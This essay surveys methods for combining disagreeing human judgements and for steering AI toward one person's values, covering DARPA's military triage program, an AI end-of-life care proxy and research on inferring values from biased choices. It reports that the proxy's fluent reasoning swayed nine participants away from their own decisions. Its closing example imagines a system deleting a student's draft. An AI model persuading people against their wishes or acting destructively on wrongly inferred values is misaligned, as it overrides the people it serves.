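The simplest way to settle a disagreement is by majority vote, which treats everyone as equally reliable. A method introduced by Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, instead estimates how reliable each person is, without needing an answer key. They had patient records in mind, where many of the entries may be wrong. Toloka, a data-labelling company, includes the method in its software. It works as follows:

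1. Take the majority answer to each case as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each person's answers with these guesses to estimate their error rates. The rates can differ by type of case, since a doctor may rarely miss an emergency but often suspect one where there is none.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer, giving more weight to people who seem accurate.
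4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose half of all patients have an emergency. Doctor A is right 90% of the time, and doctors B and C are each right 60% of the time. If A says that a patient has an emergency and the other two say not, the odds of an emergency are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4 to 1,

or 80%, so A overrules the majority.

The calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently. If B and C learned the same misconception at the same hospital, they will often agree, and the method may therefore overestimate their accuracy.

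The method also assumes that every case has one true answer. Suppose three medics go by severity and two by moral merit, and the two considerations conflict in half of the cases. The vote in those cases is always three to two for severity. The method will estimate that the first three medics are always right and that the other two are right half the time, which is no better than chance, so it will give those two medics' answers no weight. Collecting more cases would only make the estimate look more certain.

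The Dawid-Skene method therefore suits questions with a correct answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Applied to the thief and the bystander, it would treat the two people with the minority moral view as incompetent.

### Predicting the whole distribution

Developers can instead keep all the answers and train a model to predict their distribution. When severity and merit conflict, the target for these five medics would be 60% for severity and 40% for merit.

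*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on learning from disagreement. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for one or more of four datasets, which covered sarcasm, irony in nine languages, whether two questions mean the same thing, and the 500 sentence pairs that Chew and colleagues analysed. One task was to predict how the annotators' answers were divided. For example, two annotators thought that "yeah i can believe that" implied "I agree with what you said", and two thought it did not, so the correct prediction was an even split. Another task was to predict each annotator's answer.

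The size of the improvement varied greatly between datasets. On irony, the best predicted distributions were off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a baseline that gave every item the same distribution. The best system got 28.9% of individual answers about irony wrong, only slightly better than the 31.6% from always predicting the most common answer. On the sentence pairs, the best system got 12.4% wrong, compared with 34.5% for that same baseline. The irony dataset had 506 annotators, while the sentence pairs had only four. The best systems for the sentence pairs also used explanations written by those four annotators, which few datasets include.

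The overall winner gained most from examples of each annotator's past answers, while details such as age and gender made almost no difference. Some smaller models did benefit from demographic details, especially nationality and ethnicity. The three leading systems all predicted each annotator's answer and then combined those predictions into a distribution. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well these systems would predict a new person's answers.

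Predicting the distribution preserves both minority views and mistakes. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) notes that the same answers can contain both. A 60–40 split could also mean that three medics firmly favour severity and two firmly favour merit, or that all five are undecided and lean slightly towards severity. Asking them again would distinguish these possibilities, but someone would still have to decide whom to treat.

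### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the user decide whose views should count. They tested their system on a dataset of 107,620 online comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 had rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). When the researchers reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, two raters disagreed about 36% of the time.

The user fills 12 jury seats by specifying characteristics recorded in the dataset, such as gender, race or politics. The system draws 12 matching people at random, predicts how each would rate the comment and averages the predictions. It does this for 100 juries and takes the median result. The user can see how often another draw would have reached a different verdict, and the smallest change to the jury's make-up that would reverse the verdict.

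The jury system's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes the same prediction for everyone. A version given people's groups but not their individual rating histories was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from using those histories. The standard classifier was least accurate for Black raters, with an error of 1.12, compared with 0.65 for the jury system.

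Sixteen online moderators composed juries for a hypothetical platform. Compared with the original dataset, their juries had 2.9 times the proportion of non-White people and 31.5 times the proportion of non-binary people. The juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on about 14% of comments, which tended to be the ones people disagreed about more. Some of the verdicts may have changed because the jury system predicts ratings better, not because the juries had different members. Running the same system with the dataset's original mix of people would separate the two effects.

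A jury still has to reach one verdict, so jurors in the minority can be outvoted. The jurors are simulated, many from only about 20 ratings each, and they can't persuade one another as real jurors might. The system also doesn't prevent a user from choosing bigoted jurors or leaving out the people a comment targets. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that companies could use juries to avoid blame for their decisions. They recommend publishing the make-up of any jury in use so the people affected can challenge it.

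### One reward model for a divided group

Developers who train a single reward model on everyone's comparisons are also choosing how to combine people's views, often without realising it. Suppose 100 people each compare every pair among three answers to a question. Fifty-one of them rank A first, B second and C third. The other 49 rank B first, C second and A third. Fitting one score per answer with the Bradley-Terry formula gives the following results.

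| Comparison | People who choose the first answer | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 51% | 33% |
| A or C | 51% | 69% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

A wins both of its head-to-head votes, but B wins the most comparisons overall. A wins 51 + 51 = 102 times, B 49 + 100 = 149 times and C 49 times. The reward model gives B the highest score and predicts that 67% of people will choose B over A, when only 49% do. One score per answer cannot fit all three results. The unanimous preference for B over C pushes their scores far apart, and A's score ends up between them.

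Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that a reward model trained on people's pooled comparisons ranks outputs by their average share of wins, provided it has unlimited data and every pair is compared equally often. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count.

A majority prefers A to each alternative, which is a good argument for choosing it. B wins only because the options include C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A would have won by 51 votes to 49. But everyone ranks B first or second, while 49 people rank A last, so there is also a good argument for B.

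The rankings don't settle the matter because they leave out how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose the 51 would give A a 10 and B a 9, and the 49 would give B a 10 and A a 0. B then averages 9.5 and A averages 5.1. But if the 51 would give A a 10 and B a 1, and the 49 would give B a 2 and A a 0, A averages 5.1 and B only 1.5. With suitable scores for C, each group's rankings would be the same in both cases.

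Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. In their example, a chatbot advises students applying to US colleges. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. Most users then have a little less to read, but others may miss their chance of a degree. A model trained on pooled comparisons doesn't reliably follow the majority either. Siththaranjan and colleagues constructed a case in which one option wins every head-to-head vote and has the highest average benefit, but the model ranks another option above it.

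People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 51 pretended to prefer C to B, the totals would become 102 for A, 98 for B and 100 for C, and A would win.

A designer can use the same comparisons with a different rule. For example, a model could predict the share of people who prefer each answer in every pair, and the designer could choose the answer that wins the most head-to-head votes. Alternatively, the reward model could give each answer a range of possible scores. The range for A would be wide, so the designer would know that people are divided.

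Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a mix of comparisons, some based on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, without telling the model which standard applied. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. When the researchers instead used a score near the bottom of each answer's range, this fell to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 68% to 66%. Scoring A and B this way would favour B. But the method gives the most influence to whoever dislikes an answer most, which is sensible if the answer could injure them and less so if they merely find it annoying.

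The designer therefore has to decide whose comparisons to collect, which answers to compare, whether strong preferences should count for more, and whether to follow the majority or look for an answer that nearly everyone can accept. When people want different poems, a system can be steered to each person's taste (the subject of the next section), so their tastes don't have to be combined. But a hospital that wants the same triage policy on every shift has to decide how to combine differing judgements.

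## Matching one particular decision-maker

DARPA's In the Moment program is the most direct attempt to build AI that follows one person's judgement in decisions without a right answer. It tests whether people will be more willing to hand over difficult decisions to an AI that decides as they would.

### The In the Moment program

DARPA's program aims to measure how people differ in making high-stakes decisions, recreate the pressures of those decisions in virtual reality, build algorithms that can match a group or an individual, and develop a theory that predicts decisions and delegation in other fields. DARPA contrasts this work with chatbot research, where alignment mainly means preventing offensive behaviour.

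According to the defence publication Soldiermod, BBN Technologies and Soar Technology measure people, Kitware and Parallax build the algorithms, and CACI runs the evaluation. This separation helps prevent developers from evaluating their own work, although CACI's presentation of the results also names researchers from Kitware and BBN.

The first phase dealt with military triage where supplies and staff are short. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the second phase began in April 2025 and added cyber defence, where decisions trade off the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. For example, disconnecting an infected server may protect secret files but cut off the people who need them. The second phase also aims for AI that decides without human supervision. Its target is for people to prefer a matched system to an unmatched one 85% of the time, up from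 60% in the first phase.

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues define four attributes for triage:

- **Merit focus** is how far a person prioritises patients by their moral responsibility for the situation.
- **Affiliation focus** is how far they prioritise patients with closer ties to their own military unit.
- **Personal safety** is how far they put their own safety first when triage becomes dangerous.
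- **Search or stay** is how far they prefer looking for more casualties to treating the ones they have found.

The choice between the thief and the bystander depends mostly on merit focus. The choice to search or stay is less purely a matter of values, since a medic who doubts there is anyone else to find may stay for that reason alone.

### Measuring a person's profile

Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, describes an alignment score between the person who would delegate a decision and the algorithm that would make it. To calculate the score, researchers first need the person's attribute profile, a set of numbers for how much weight the person gives each attribute. They build the profile by presenting short scenarios, called probes, that each force a choice on one attribute, and scoring the answers.

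*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) explains how this worked in earlier trials, which used two other attributes, volume of life and quality of life. A medic who scored high on volume of life would treat several moderately injured people instead of one severely injured person if that saved more lives. A medic who scored high on quality of life would favour casualties likely to recover good everyday functioning.

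A medic who always takes a middle course and one who alternates between extremes may both average 0.5 on an attribute, so Cohn and colleagues represent each attribute as a distribution, a smooth curve showing how often the person's choices fall at each level. They compare a person with an AI system by measuring how much their curves differ. When they used a single number as the target instead, alignment scores bunched between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for decisions designed to match the target perfectly.

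Curves need more data than averages do. Preliminary analyses suggested that an accurate profile would take 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario, but one trial used about 12 per attribute and the next used six. Smoothing a few answers into a curve adds no information about the person. Regression weights have the same problem when a medic has judged too few cases.

The method also assumes that attributes are stable. Cohn and colleagues describe a medic who first treats the casualties most likely to survive, then turns to the most critical ones once enough lives are safe. They regard this as one steady value that the medic expresses differently as circumstances change. That may be right, but almost any change of behaviour could fit the same explanation unless researchers predict when the medic will switch.

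### Choosing the option closest to the profile

The simplest way to steer a language model is to describe the profile in the prompt and let the model choose. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, use the model only to score the options. Their method, few-shot comparative regression, works as follows:

1. The model receives a scenario, all the options and the definition of one attribute. It also receives five examples, which are similar scenarios whose options already have scores. The examples include every possible score, so they work as a rough marking guide.
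2. For each option, the model writes a short reason and then a score from 0 to 1. Because it sees all the options together, it can compare them.
3. The model repeats this for every other attribute. Running it five times and averaging the scores makes them more reliable.
4. A formula calculates how far each option's scores are from the person's profile, and the system chooses the closest option.

For two attributes, the distance is

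√[(target₁ − score₁)² + (target₂ − score₂)²].

Suppose a medic's profile is 0.8 for merit focus and 0.2 for affiliation focus. One option is to treat a bystander from the medic's own unit, which scores 0.9 for merit and 0.6 for affiliation. The other is to treat a stranger who was partly to blame for the accident, which scores 0.5 and 0.2. The distances are

√[(0.8 − 0.9)² + (0.2 − 0.6)²] = 0.41 for the bystander, and

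√[(0.8 − 0.5)² + (0.2 − 0.2)²] = 0.30 for the stranger.

The system treats the stranger. Treating the bystander would be closer to the medic's target for merit, but it would look too much like favouring the unit.

The medic might find this odd, since they care a great deal about merit and may not mind that the deserving patient is a colleague. The formula gives both attributes equal weight. If the squared gap on merit had more than twice the weight of the squared gap on affiliation, the bystander would be closer. Adams and colleagues suggest unequal weights as future work, and Kitware has since added a step that predicts which attributes are relevant to a case.

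The formula also penalises an option for going beyond the target. In a weighted sum, by contrast, more merit always counts in a casualty's favour if the weight on merit is positive. The distance rule suits attributes that a person wants in moderation, such as the length of an answer, but it's less clear that a medic who scores 0.8 on merit would object to an option that scores 1.

### How well steering works

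Adams and colleagues tested their method on two existing datasets. One contains chatbot replies to moral questions, labelled for six values such as care, fairness and loyalty. The other contains pairs of answers to users' requests, labelled for five qualities such as helpfulness and length. They sampled 60 profiles for the first dataset and 50 for the second, and counted a choice as correct if the labels humans had given it were closest to the profile. Random guessing between two answers would be right half the time.

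| Dataset | Language model | Profile described in the prompt | Scores and distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral questions | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral questions | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| Users' requests | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| Users' requests | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Scoring beat prompting every time, but on moral questions even the larger model was wrong about 41% of the time. Some of these errors may come from the labels, which combine the opinions of only three crowd workers per reply.

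The examples alone do not explain the advantage. When Adams and colleagues added worked examples to the prompting method, its accuracy hardly changed or fell slightly. Prompting also worked poorly for profiles that were low on every attribute, because the models' training had biased them towards helpful and moral answers. Separating the scores from the choice reduced this problem. That matters in triage, where a low merit focus is a respectable position and a system should be able to follow it as easily as a high one.

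Prompting did much better in Ravichandran and colleagues' triage tests, where describing the target in the prompt raised average accuracy across four language models from about 50% to between 66% and 75%. Those scenarios generally test one attribute at a time, with the target at one extreme, whereas real people have intermediate scores on several attributes at once. On users' requests, the accuracy of prompting fell to the level of guessing when the profile included all five qualities.

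The scoring method takes longer to run, but a developer can save the scores and reuse them for another person. Seven levels on each of six values give 117,649 possible profiles, and the same scores work for all of them. A hospital could therefore switch the system's profile at each shift change without running the language model again on the same cases.

These tests measure how well a system follows a given profile, but not whether the profile captures a person, because Adams and colleagues sampled the profiles at random and compared the results with labels rather than anyone's decisions. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025) applies steering outside triage. It adapts the prompting method of Hu and colleagues to match people with different attitudes to risk, and compares it with a system that relies on earlier cases.

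### Whether medics trust a matched system

In the first real test of the program's main idea, Cohn and colleagues asked 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics to rate decisions by anonymous decision-makers, without saying whether these were people or AI systems. How closely a decision-maker matched a participant did not significantly predict the participant's trust, for either volume or quality of life.

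The researchers then added a score for the severity of each casualty's injuries, shortened the scenarios and showed participants the options that the decision-maker had rejected. In the next trial, a closer match on volume of life predicted more trust and more willingness to delegate, but a closer match on quality of life did not. They then developed a new way to score the profiles, based on how a larger group had answered the same probes. When they rescored the trial this way, a closer match on either attribute predicted more trust and more willingness to delegate.

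The new scoring may well be better, but the researchers introduced it after the old scoring gave a disappointing result, and they tested it on the same trial. It needed confirmation with new participants.

McVay and colleagues' evaluation provides some evidence, with different attributes and 64 military medical staff. They recruited 75 people, most of them combat medics, from an Air National Guard unit in Virginia and an Army division in Hawaii. Each participant answered the probes, then saw decisions by a system that matched their profile closely, a system that matched it poorly and an unsteered baseline. Participants trusted a system more when it matched them more closely, with a correlation of 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once. When they had to choose between the closely matched system and the baseline, they delegated to the matched one 85% of the time, which met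 the program's new target.

The correlation of 0.22, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust, can be consistent with the forced-choice result. Some medics may rate every system more generously than others do. This difference, called level noise, weakens the correlation but doesn't affect a forced choice. A forced choice also counts a slight preference the same as a strong one.

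Including a deliberately poor match probably also made the correlation larger than it would be among products a hospital might consider. And a forced choice doesn't let medics say they would rather decide for themselves. The 85% is good evidence that medics notice and like a matching pattern of decisions, but weaker evidence that they would delegate decisions about a real casualty.

McVay and colleagues also tested whether the written probes predict behaviour in a more realistic setting. In open-ended virtual-reality scenarios, participants' attribute scores predicted the order in which they treated casualties, whom they evacuated and how they tagged casualties for priority. There were also effects involving proximity and the appearance of a threat. This supports the idea that the profiles measure more than how people answer questionnaires. McVay and colleagues do not give the sizes of these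 effects, so it's unclear whether the profiles are accurate enough to predict what a particular medic will do.

### Agreement is not the same as good judgement

People find a decision-maker sensible if it makes the choices they would have made. A medic with a high affiliation focus would probably prefer a system that favours their own unit, but casualties from other units might not. The participants in these trials judged the systems from the position of the person delegating, so their trust is weak evidence that the decisions were fair to the patients.

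A matched system would also reproduce any mistakes in the medic's profile. If a medic underestimates how many casualties remain undiscovered, they may score low on searching and trust a system that stays put. The program's evaluation therefore measures acceptance, not whether the system improves on the medic. Researchers could use outcomes to check for improvement on some parts of the decision, such as who will survive without treatment.

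Even so, matching may be useful where several decisions are defensible and someone is accountable for the result. A medic who has to defend a system's choice can do so more easily if they could have made the same choice themselves.

### Explanations add less than agreement

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations also increase trust. In the study, 263 civilians with no medical training made decisions in triage scenarios. After each decision, they saw an artificial decision-maker make either the same kind of choice or the opposite one in a similar case. Some participants saw its explanation automatically, some could press a button to read it, and others got none.

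Agreement raised the odds of a higher trust rating by 87% among people who had the button. The correlation between agreement and trust was 0.15 for participants from Reddit and 0.22 for those from a paid survey site, similar to the military result. Having no explanation lowered the odds of a higher rating by 36%, but this could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.10). Showing the explanation automatically instead of using the button made almost no difference.

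Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the decision, but their figures do not support this. None of the differences in the effect of explanations between agreement and disagreement was statistically significant, and the largest was in the opposite direction: compared with the button, having no explanation lowered the odds of a higher rating by 36% when the decision-maker disagreed with the participant, but by only about 10% when it agreed. That would make sense if people mainly want reasons for decisions they would not have made, but this pilot cannot settle the question.

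An explanation can also reveal that a system made the right choice for the wrong reason. A system might treat the bystander first because they belong to the medic's unit, when the medic would do so on merit. Their choices would match until a stranger deserved to be treated first. *Position*, a 2026 paper, argues that AI for high-stakes decisions should reason as its users do and report that reasoning faithfully. Many users in its survey called this essential when they cared about the reasons for a decision. Adams and colleagues' method shows a medic part of the reasoning by giving each option's score on each attribute.

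### An AI proxy for end-of-life care

An unconscious patient cannot overrule a system that gets them wrong, as a medic could. Advance care planning asks people to say what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide, but a relative often has to interpret those wishes later. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that such proxies misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases, and many older people have nobody to act as a proxy.

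Sim and colleagues built a prototype AI proxy with GPT-4o and tried it with 15 people aged 41 to 68. Participants listed what made life meaningful to them and what they wanted from care, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness, and decided in each whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. After each decision, they saw the proxy's recommendation and its reasons, and said whether they agreed. Their answers went into the prompt for the next scenario.

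Participants said they agreed with the proxy in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%, but in nine of those cases they had chosen the opposite before seeing its recommendation. The proxy therefore predicted 56 of their 75 decisions, or about 75%. Giving everyone the group's most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53. Those answers are known only after people have decided, but the comparison suggests that the proxy's knowledge of each person may have added little.

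The proxy recommended the opposite of what someone had chosen 19 times, and in nine of those cases the person then accepted its decision as their own. This is perhaps the most important result. The proxy's reasons may have helped people see what they really wanted, or people may have given up what they wanted because the argument was fluent. Sim and colleagues suggest that the reasoning could help people reflect, but also note that the person and the system influenced each other. A developer who measured agreement only after people had seen the recommendation would count persuasion as accuracy.

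During the session, nine of the 15 participants also revised at least one of the preferences they had entered, most often their goals for care or the trade-offs with pain and cost. A profile measured once, years before a crisis, may no longer describe the person. Participants suggested several uses for the proxy, including helping people work out their wishes, defending those wishes in a family dispute, and making decisions that a human would have to approve. The first use avoids much of the risk because the person can still correct the proxy.

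### Delegating to avoid responsibility

People may also delegate for reasons unrelated to how well a system matches them. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave people a choice between two real donations, a mosquito net for one child (the default) or vitamin A supplements for seven. Participants could decide themselves or delegate the choice, either to an AI or to another participant, and they learned nothing about how the delegate would decide. The researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten.

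In the first study, with 800 participants, mostly students, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was a person. In a second study with more than 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Earlier research had found that people dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions. Hüholt and Szech suggest that this changes when people would otherwise have to make the decision themselves, although most of their participants still decided for themselves.

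To test whether people wanted to pass on responsibility, the researchers made the donation hypothetical for half of the participants in the second study. When the donation was real, participants delegated to the AI more often (29.7% against 25.9%) and to a person less often (15.9% against 20.7%). People who could delegate to an AI also rated AI's ability to make such decisions slightly higher when the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech interpret this as people persuading themselves that the AI is capable so they can feel justified in handing over the choice.

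The participants' own explanations fit this only partly. In the first study, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said that it would make a better decision, and only 19% mentioned handing over responsibility, compared with 44% of those who delegated to a person. But the researchers think people justify delegating by adopting the belief that the AI would do better, so we can't tell from the explanations which of the two accounts is right. The difference between real and hypothetical donations is stronger evidence, though the effect on delegation to the AI was only about four percentage points.

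The human delegate was another participant with no special expertise, so a medic might still prefer an experienced colleague to an AI. However, people who found the choice very difficult delegated much more often (41%) than those who found it very easy (17%), and the In the Moment program deals with difficult choices. If a tired medic hands over the choice between the thief and the bystander, that may show only that they don't want to make it.

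### When delegating makes sense

People often delegate to those whose priorities differ from their own. An investor may use a financial adviser despite disliking the fees, because the adviser knows more. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) argues that before delegating to an AI, a person should weigh how closely its values match theirs, how accurate its beliefs are, and its reach, meaning the actions and situations available to it.

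One of their examples shows how values and accuracy trade off. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she opens it. Bob can first rule out one amount that the box does not contain. If he shared Alice's values, he would leave the box shut whenever the two remaining amounts averaged less than zero, and Alice would get 2.33 on average by delegating to him.

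Now suppose that opening the box is worth either 4 more or 3 less to Bob than to Alice, with equal probability. Bob sometimes opens a box that Alice would want left shut, and sometimes leaves shut one that she would want opened. Her average when Bob decides falls to 1.92, slightly less than she gets by deciding for herself. Bob's information raises her average by 0.33, but the difference in values lowers it by 0.42. Alice would do better to let Bob decide if his information were slightly better or his values slightly closer to hers.

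Even when two people think alike, it can matter which options each has access to. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. Bob has access to the same three and two more, worth 2.5 and 5. Both leave the losing box shut. If each is equally likely to face any of the boxes available to them, Alice averages 0.67 and Bob 1.90, so she should delegate to Bob even if he charges her 1. Access to more options can also make delegation worse, since a more capable agent may have harmful options that Alice lacks.

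Trusting an agent with every possible decision requires much more. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, it makes sense only if Alice would come to share the agent's preferences between any two actions once she learned its beliefs and values. Even if their values were identical, she would have to expect an action to be worth at least some amount whenever she learned that the agent did. Few people could reasonably trust an AI that far, but they could still delegate a particular kind of decision to it.

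The proofs assume that both sides always maximise their expected benefit, which neither people nor language models reliably do. The framework still helps show that the In the Moment score leaves out a system's capabilities. A system that weighs merit a little differently from a medic might be a better delegate than a perfectly matched one if it detects internal bleeding that the other misses, or can monitor forty casualties at once.

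How much the match in values should count therefore depends on the case. If the medic already knows how badly the thief and the bystander are hurt and what treatment would do for them, the system's accuracy adds nothing, and the medic has little reason to accept a system with different values. If one of them may be bleeding internally, accuracy could matter more than a small difference in views about merit. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that for low-stakes, repeated decisions, people could learn when to delegate by delegating some decisions, making others themselves, and comparing the results. A medic could do this with predictions of who will deteriorate, starting in exercises.

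## Telling a person's values from their mistakes

A system cannot improve on a medic's decisions unless it can tell which ones are errors, and it cannot tell this from the decisions alone. Suppose a medic regularly gives drunk patients lower priority. The medic may think that people who drink have a weaker claim to treatment, or may mistake the signs of a head injury for drunkenness. Either way, the medic treats the same patients in the same order. A developer who wants to follow the medic's values would keep the pattern in the first case and remove it in the second.

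### Weak preferences and unreliable choices

Researchers usually allow for mistakes by assuming that people tend to choose what they value more but sometimes slip. In the standard formula, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × value), where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power of *x*, and β measures how reliably a person's choices follow their values. For two options, this becomes

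probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B))).

If β is 0, the person chooses at random. When β is large, they almost always choose the option they value more. The Bradley-Terry formula used to train reward models is the same equation with β set to 1.

Suppose a medic treats the more severely injured of two casualties first 73% of the time. A value difference of 1 with a reliability β of 1 gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. A difference of 2 with a β of 0.5 gives the same probability, because it depends only on the product of the two numbers. The medic may care a little about severity and choose fairly reliably, or care twice as much and choose half as reliably. Observing another thousand choices would make the 73% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

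This does little harm if β never changes, since doubling every value only changes the units, but it matters when reliability varies. If the medic puts severity first 88% of the time by day and 73% at night, they may care half as much about severity at night, or they may just be tired. Response times, which evidence accumulation models use, could help to tell these two explanations apart.

The formula also treats every mistake as a random slip. If a medic always mistook head injuries for drunkenness, that error would be modelled as a strong preference. Economists have a similar problem. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), choices reveal only differences in value, and without further restrictions they can't be used to work out a person's preferences, beliefs and patience together.

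### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a set of values and a "planner", which includes the person's biases and turns the values into choices. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any values, because a planner could ignore the values and produce that behaviour anyway.

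Consider someone who can have $50 for sure or toss a coin for $120, and who always takes the $50. All of these pairs fit:

| What the person values | How they choose |
|---|---|
| Money, with each extra dollar mattering less | Correctly |
| As much money as possible on average | They overestimate the chance of losing the toss |
| Taking sure payments, for its own sake | Correctly |
| Nothing | They take sure payments regardless |
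| Avoiding sure payments | They always pick what they value least |

A financial assistant should leave the person in the first row alone and correct the second person's estimate of the odds. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation would not tell the assistant which of the two it is helping. The assistant has no safe option either, because whatever it does, the person might hold values by which its shortfall is at least half the greatest possible.

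Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that this fails:

1. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone.
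2. The absurd pairs in the last three rows come close to this minimum. For someone who values nothing, the program only has to reproduce the behaviour and attach an empty set of values.
3. A realistic pair needs more information, because it has to specify how strongly each bias acts. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.
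4. Reversing both the values and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely changes the program's length. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

The third step is a conjecture supported by examples, and the argument also depends on using a reasonable programming language. But the fourth step is enough to show that simplicity alone cannot separate a person's values from their mistakes.

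In practice, nobody would believe that the person in the example wants to avoid sure payments. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. They argue that people must therefore share assumptions that did not come from observing behaviour, which they call "normative assumptions". Excluding the absurd pairs still leaves the first two rows, which both describe ordinary people.

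### Changing the situation

Observing someone in a different situation can help, if the observer makes some assumptions. In another example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he holds those cards. Seeing what she does when she knows Bob's hand would show which she wants, provided she wants the same thing on both occasions.

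*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when such tests work. A simulated person repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail, and an observer sees only the choices. Suppose a treatment works 80% of the time, but a medic notices only half of its successes, so it seems to the medic to work 40% of the time. An attentive medic whose treatment really works 40% of the time would make the same choices, so the observer can only guess which medic is biased.

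The observer can then intervene by making an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on it, while someone with a strong enough confirmation bias explains away the failures of an option they already trust and keeps choosing it. The test doesn't work on the medic who overlooks successes, because that medic notices failures normally. A hospital could stage failures only in simulated exercises. It would also have records of patients' outcomes, which Biechy and colleagues' observer lacks. The hospital could use these to detect a mistaken belief about a treatment, but not a mistaken view of who deserves it.

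### Learning a person's biases from many tasks

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from behaviour. They had to assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also had to assume either that the person's choices are close to optimal, or that the researcher knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

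They tested this on 12 simulated people moving around grids of 14 × 14 squares, where a few squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, and others gave in to nearby temptations, looked only a few steps ahead or misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the 12 also made partly random choices. The researchers inferred what each person valued from 8,000 examples of that person's behaviour. They calculated how much of the possible reward an assistant would collect for the person by acting on the inferred values, and tested how well each method predicted the person's moves on new grids.

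| Method | Share of possible reward, average of all 12 | Correct predictions for an overconfident person |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67% | 62% |
| Assume noisy choice | 80% | 60% |
| Learn biases from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 62% |
| Learn biases, starting from perfect planning | 86% | 64% |
| Learn biases without that starting point | 3% | 73% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Without the assumption that people plan fairly well, the method predicted their moves best but recovered almost nothing of what they valued. A model that accurately predicts a medic's decisions may therefore be useless for working out what the medic is trying to achieve.

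Learning the biases also introduced errors, because the neural network that represented the planner was imprecise. An exact planner that assumed perfect planning did better than every learned one for the six people without random noise, including the biased ones. For two of the noisy people, however, it collected only 9% of the reward. Shah and colleagues suggest combining what researchers already know about human biases with what they can learn from data.

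A developer could apply the method to medics by running exercises whose only goal is to save as many lives as possible. If a medic consistently underestimated internal bleeding, the system could allow for that error in other cases. This assumes that the medic adopts the goal of the exercise and makes the same mistake when one of the casualties is a thief.

### Assuming the biases in advance

A developer can instead decide beforehand which biases to expect, but assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. Shah and colleagues imagine a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. If the developer assumes that people underestimate how long work takes, the system would infer that the student wanted to finish on time. If the developer assumes that people overvalue immediate rewards, the system might infer that the student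 enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

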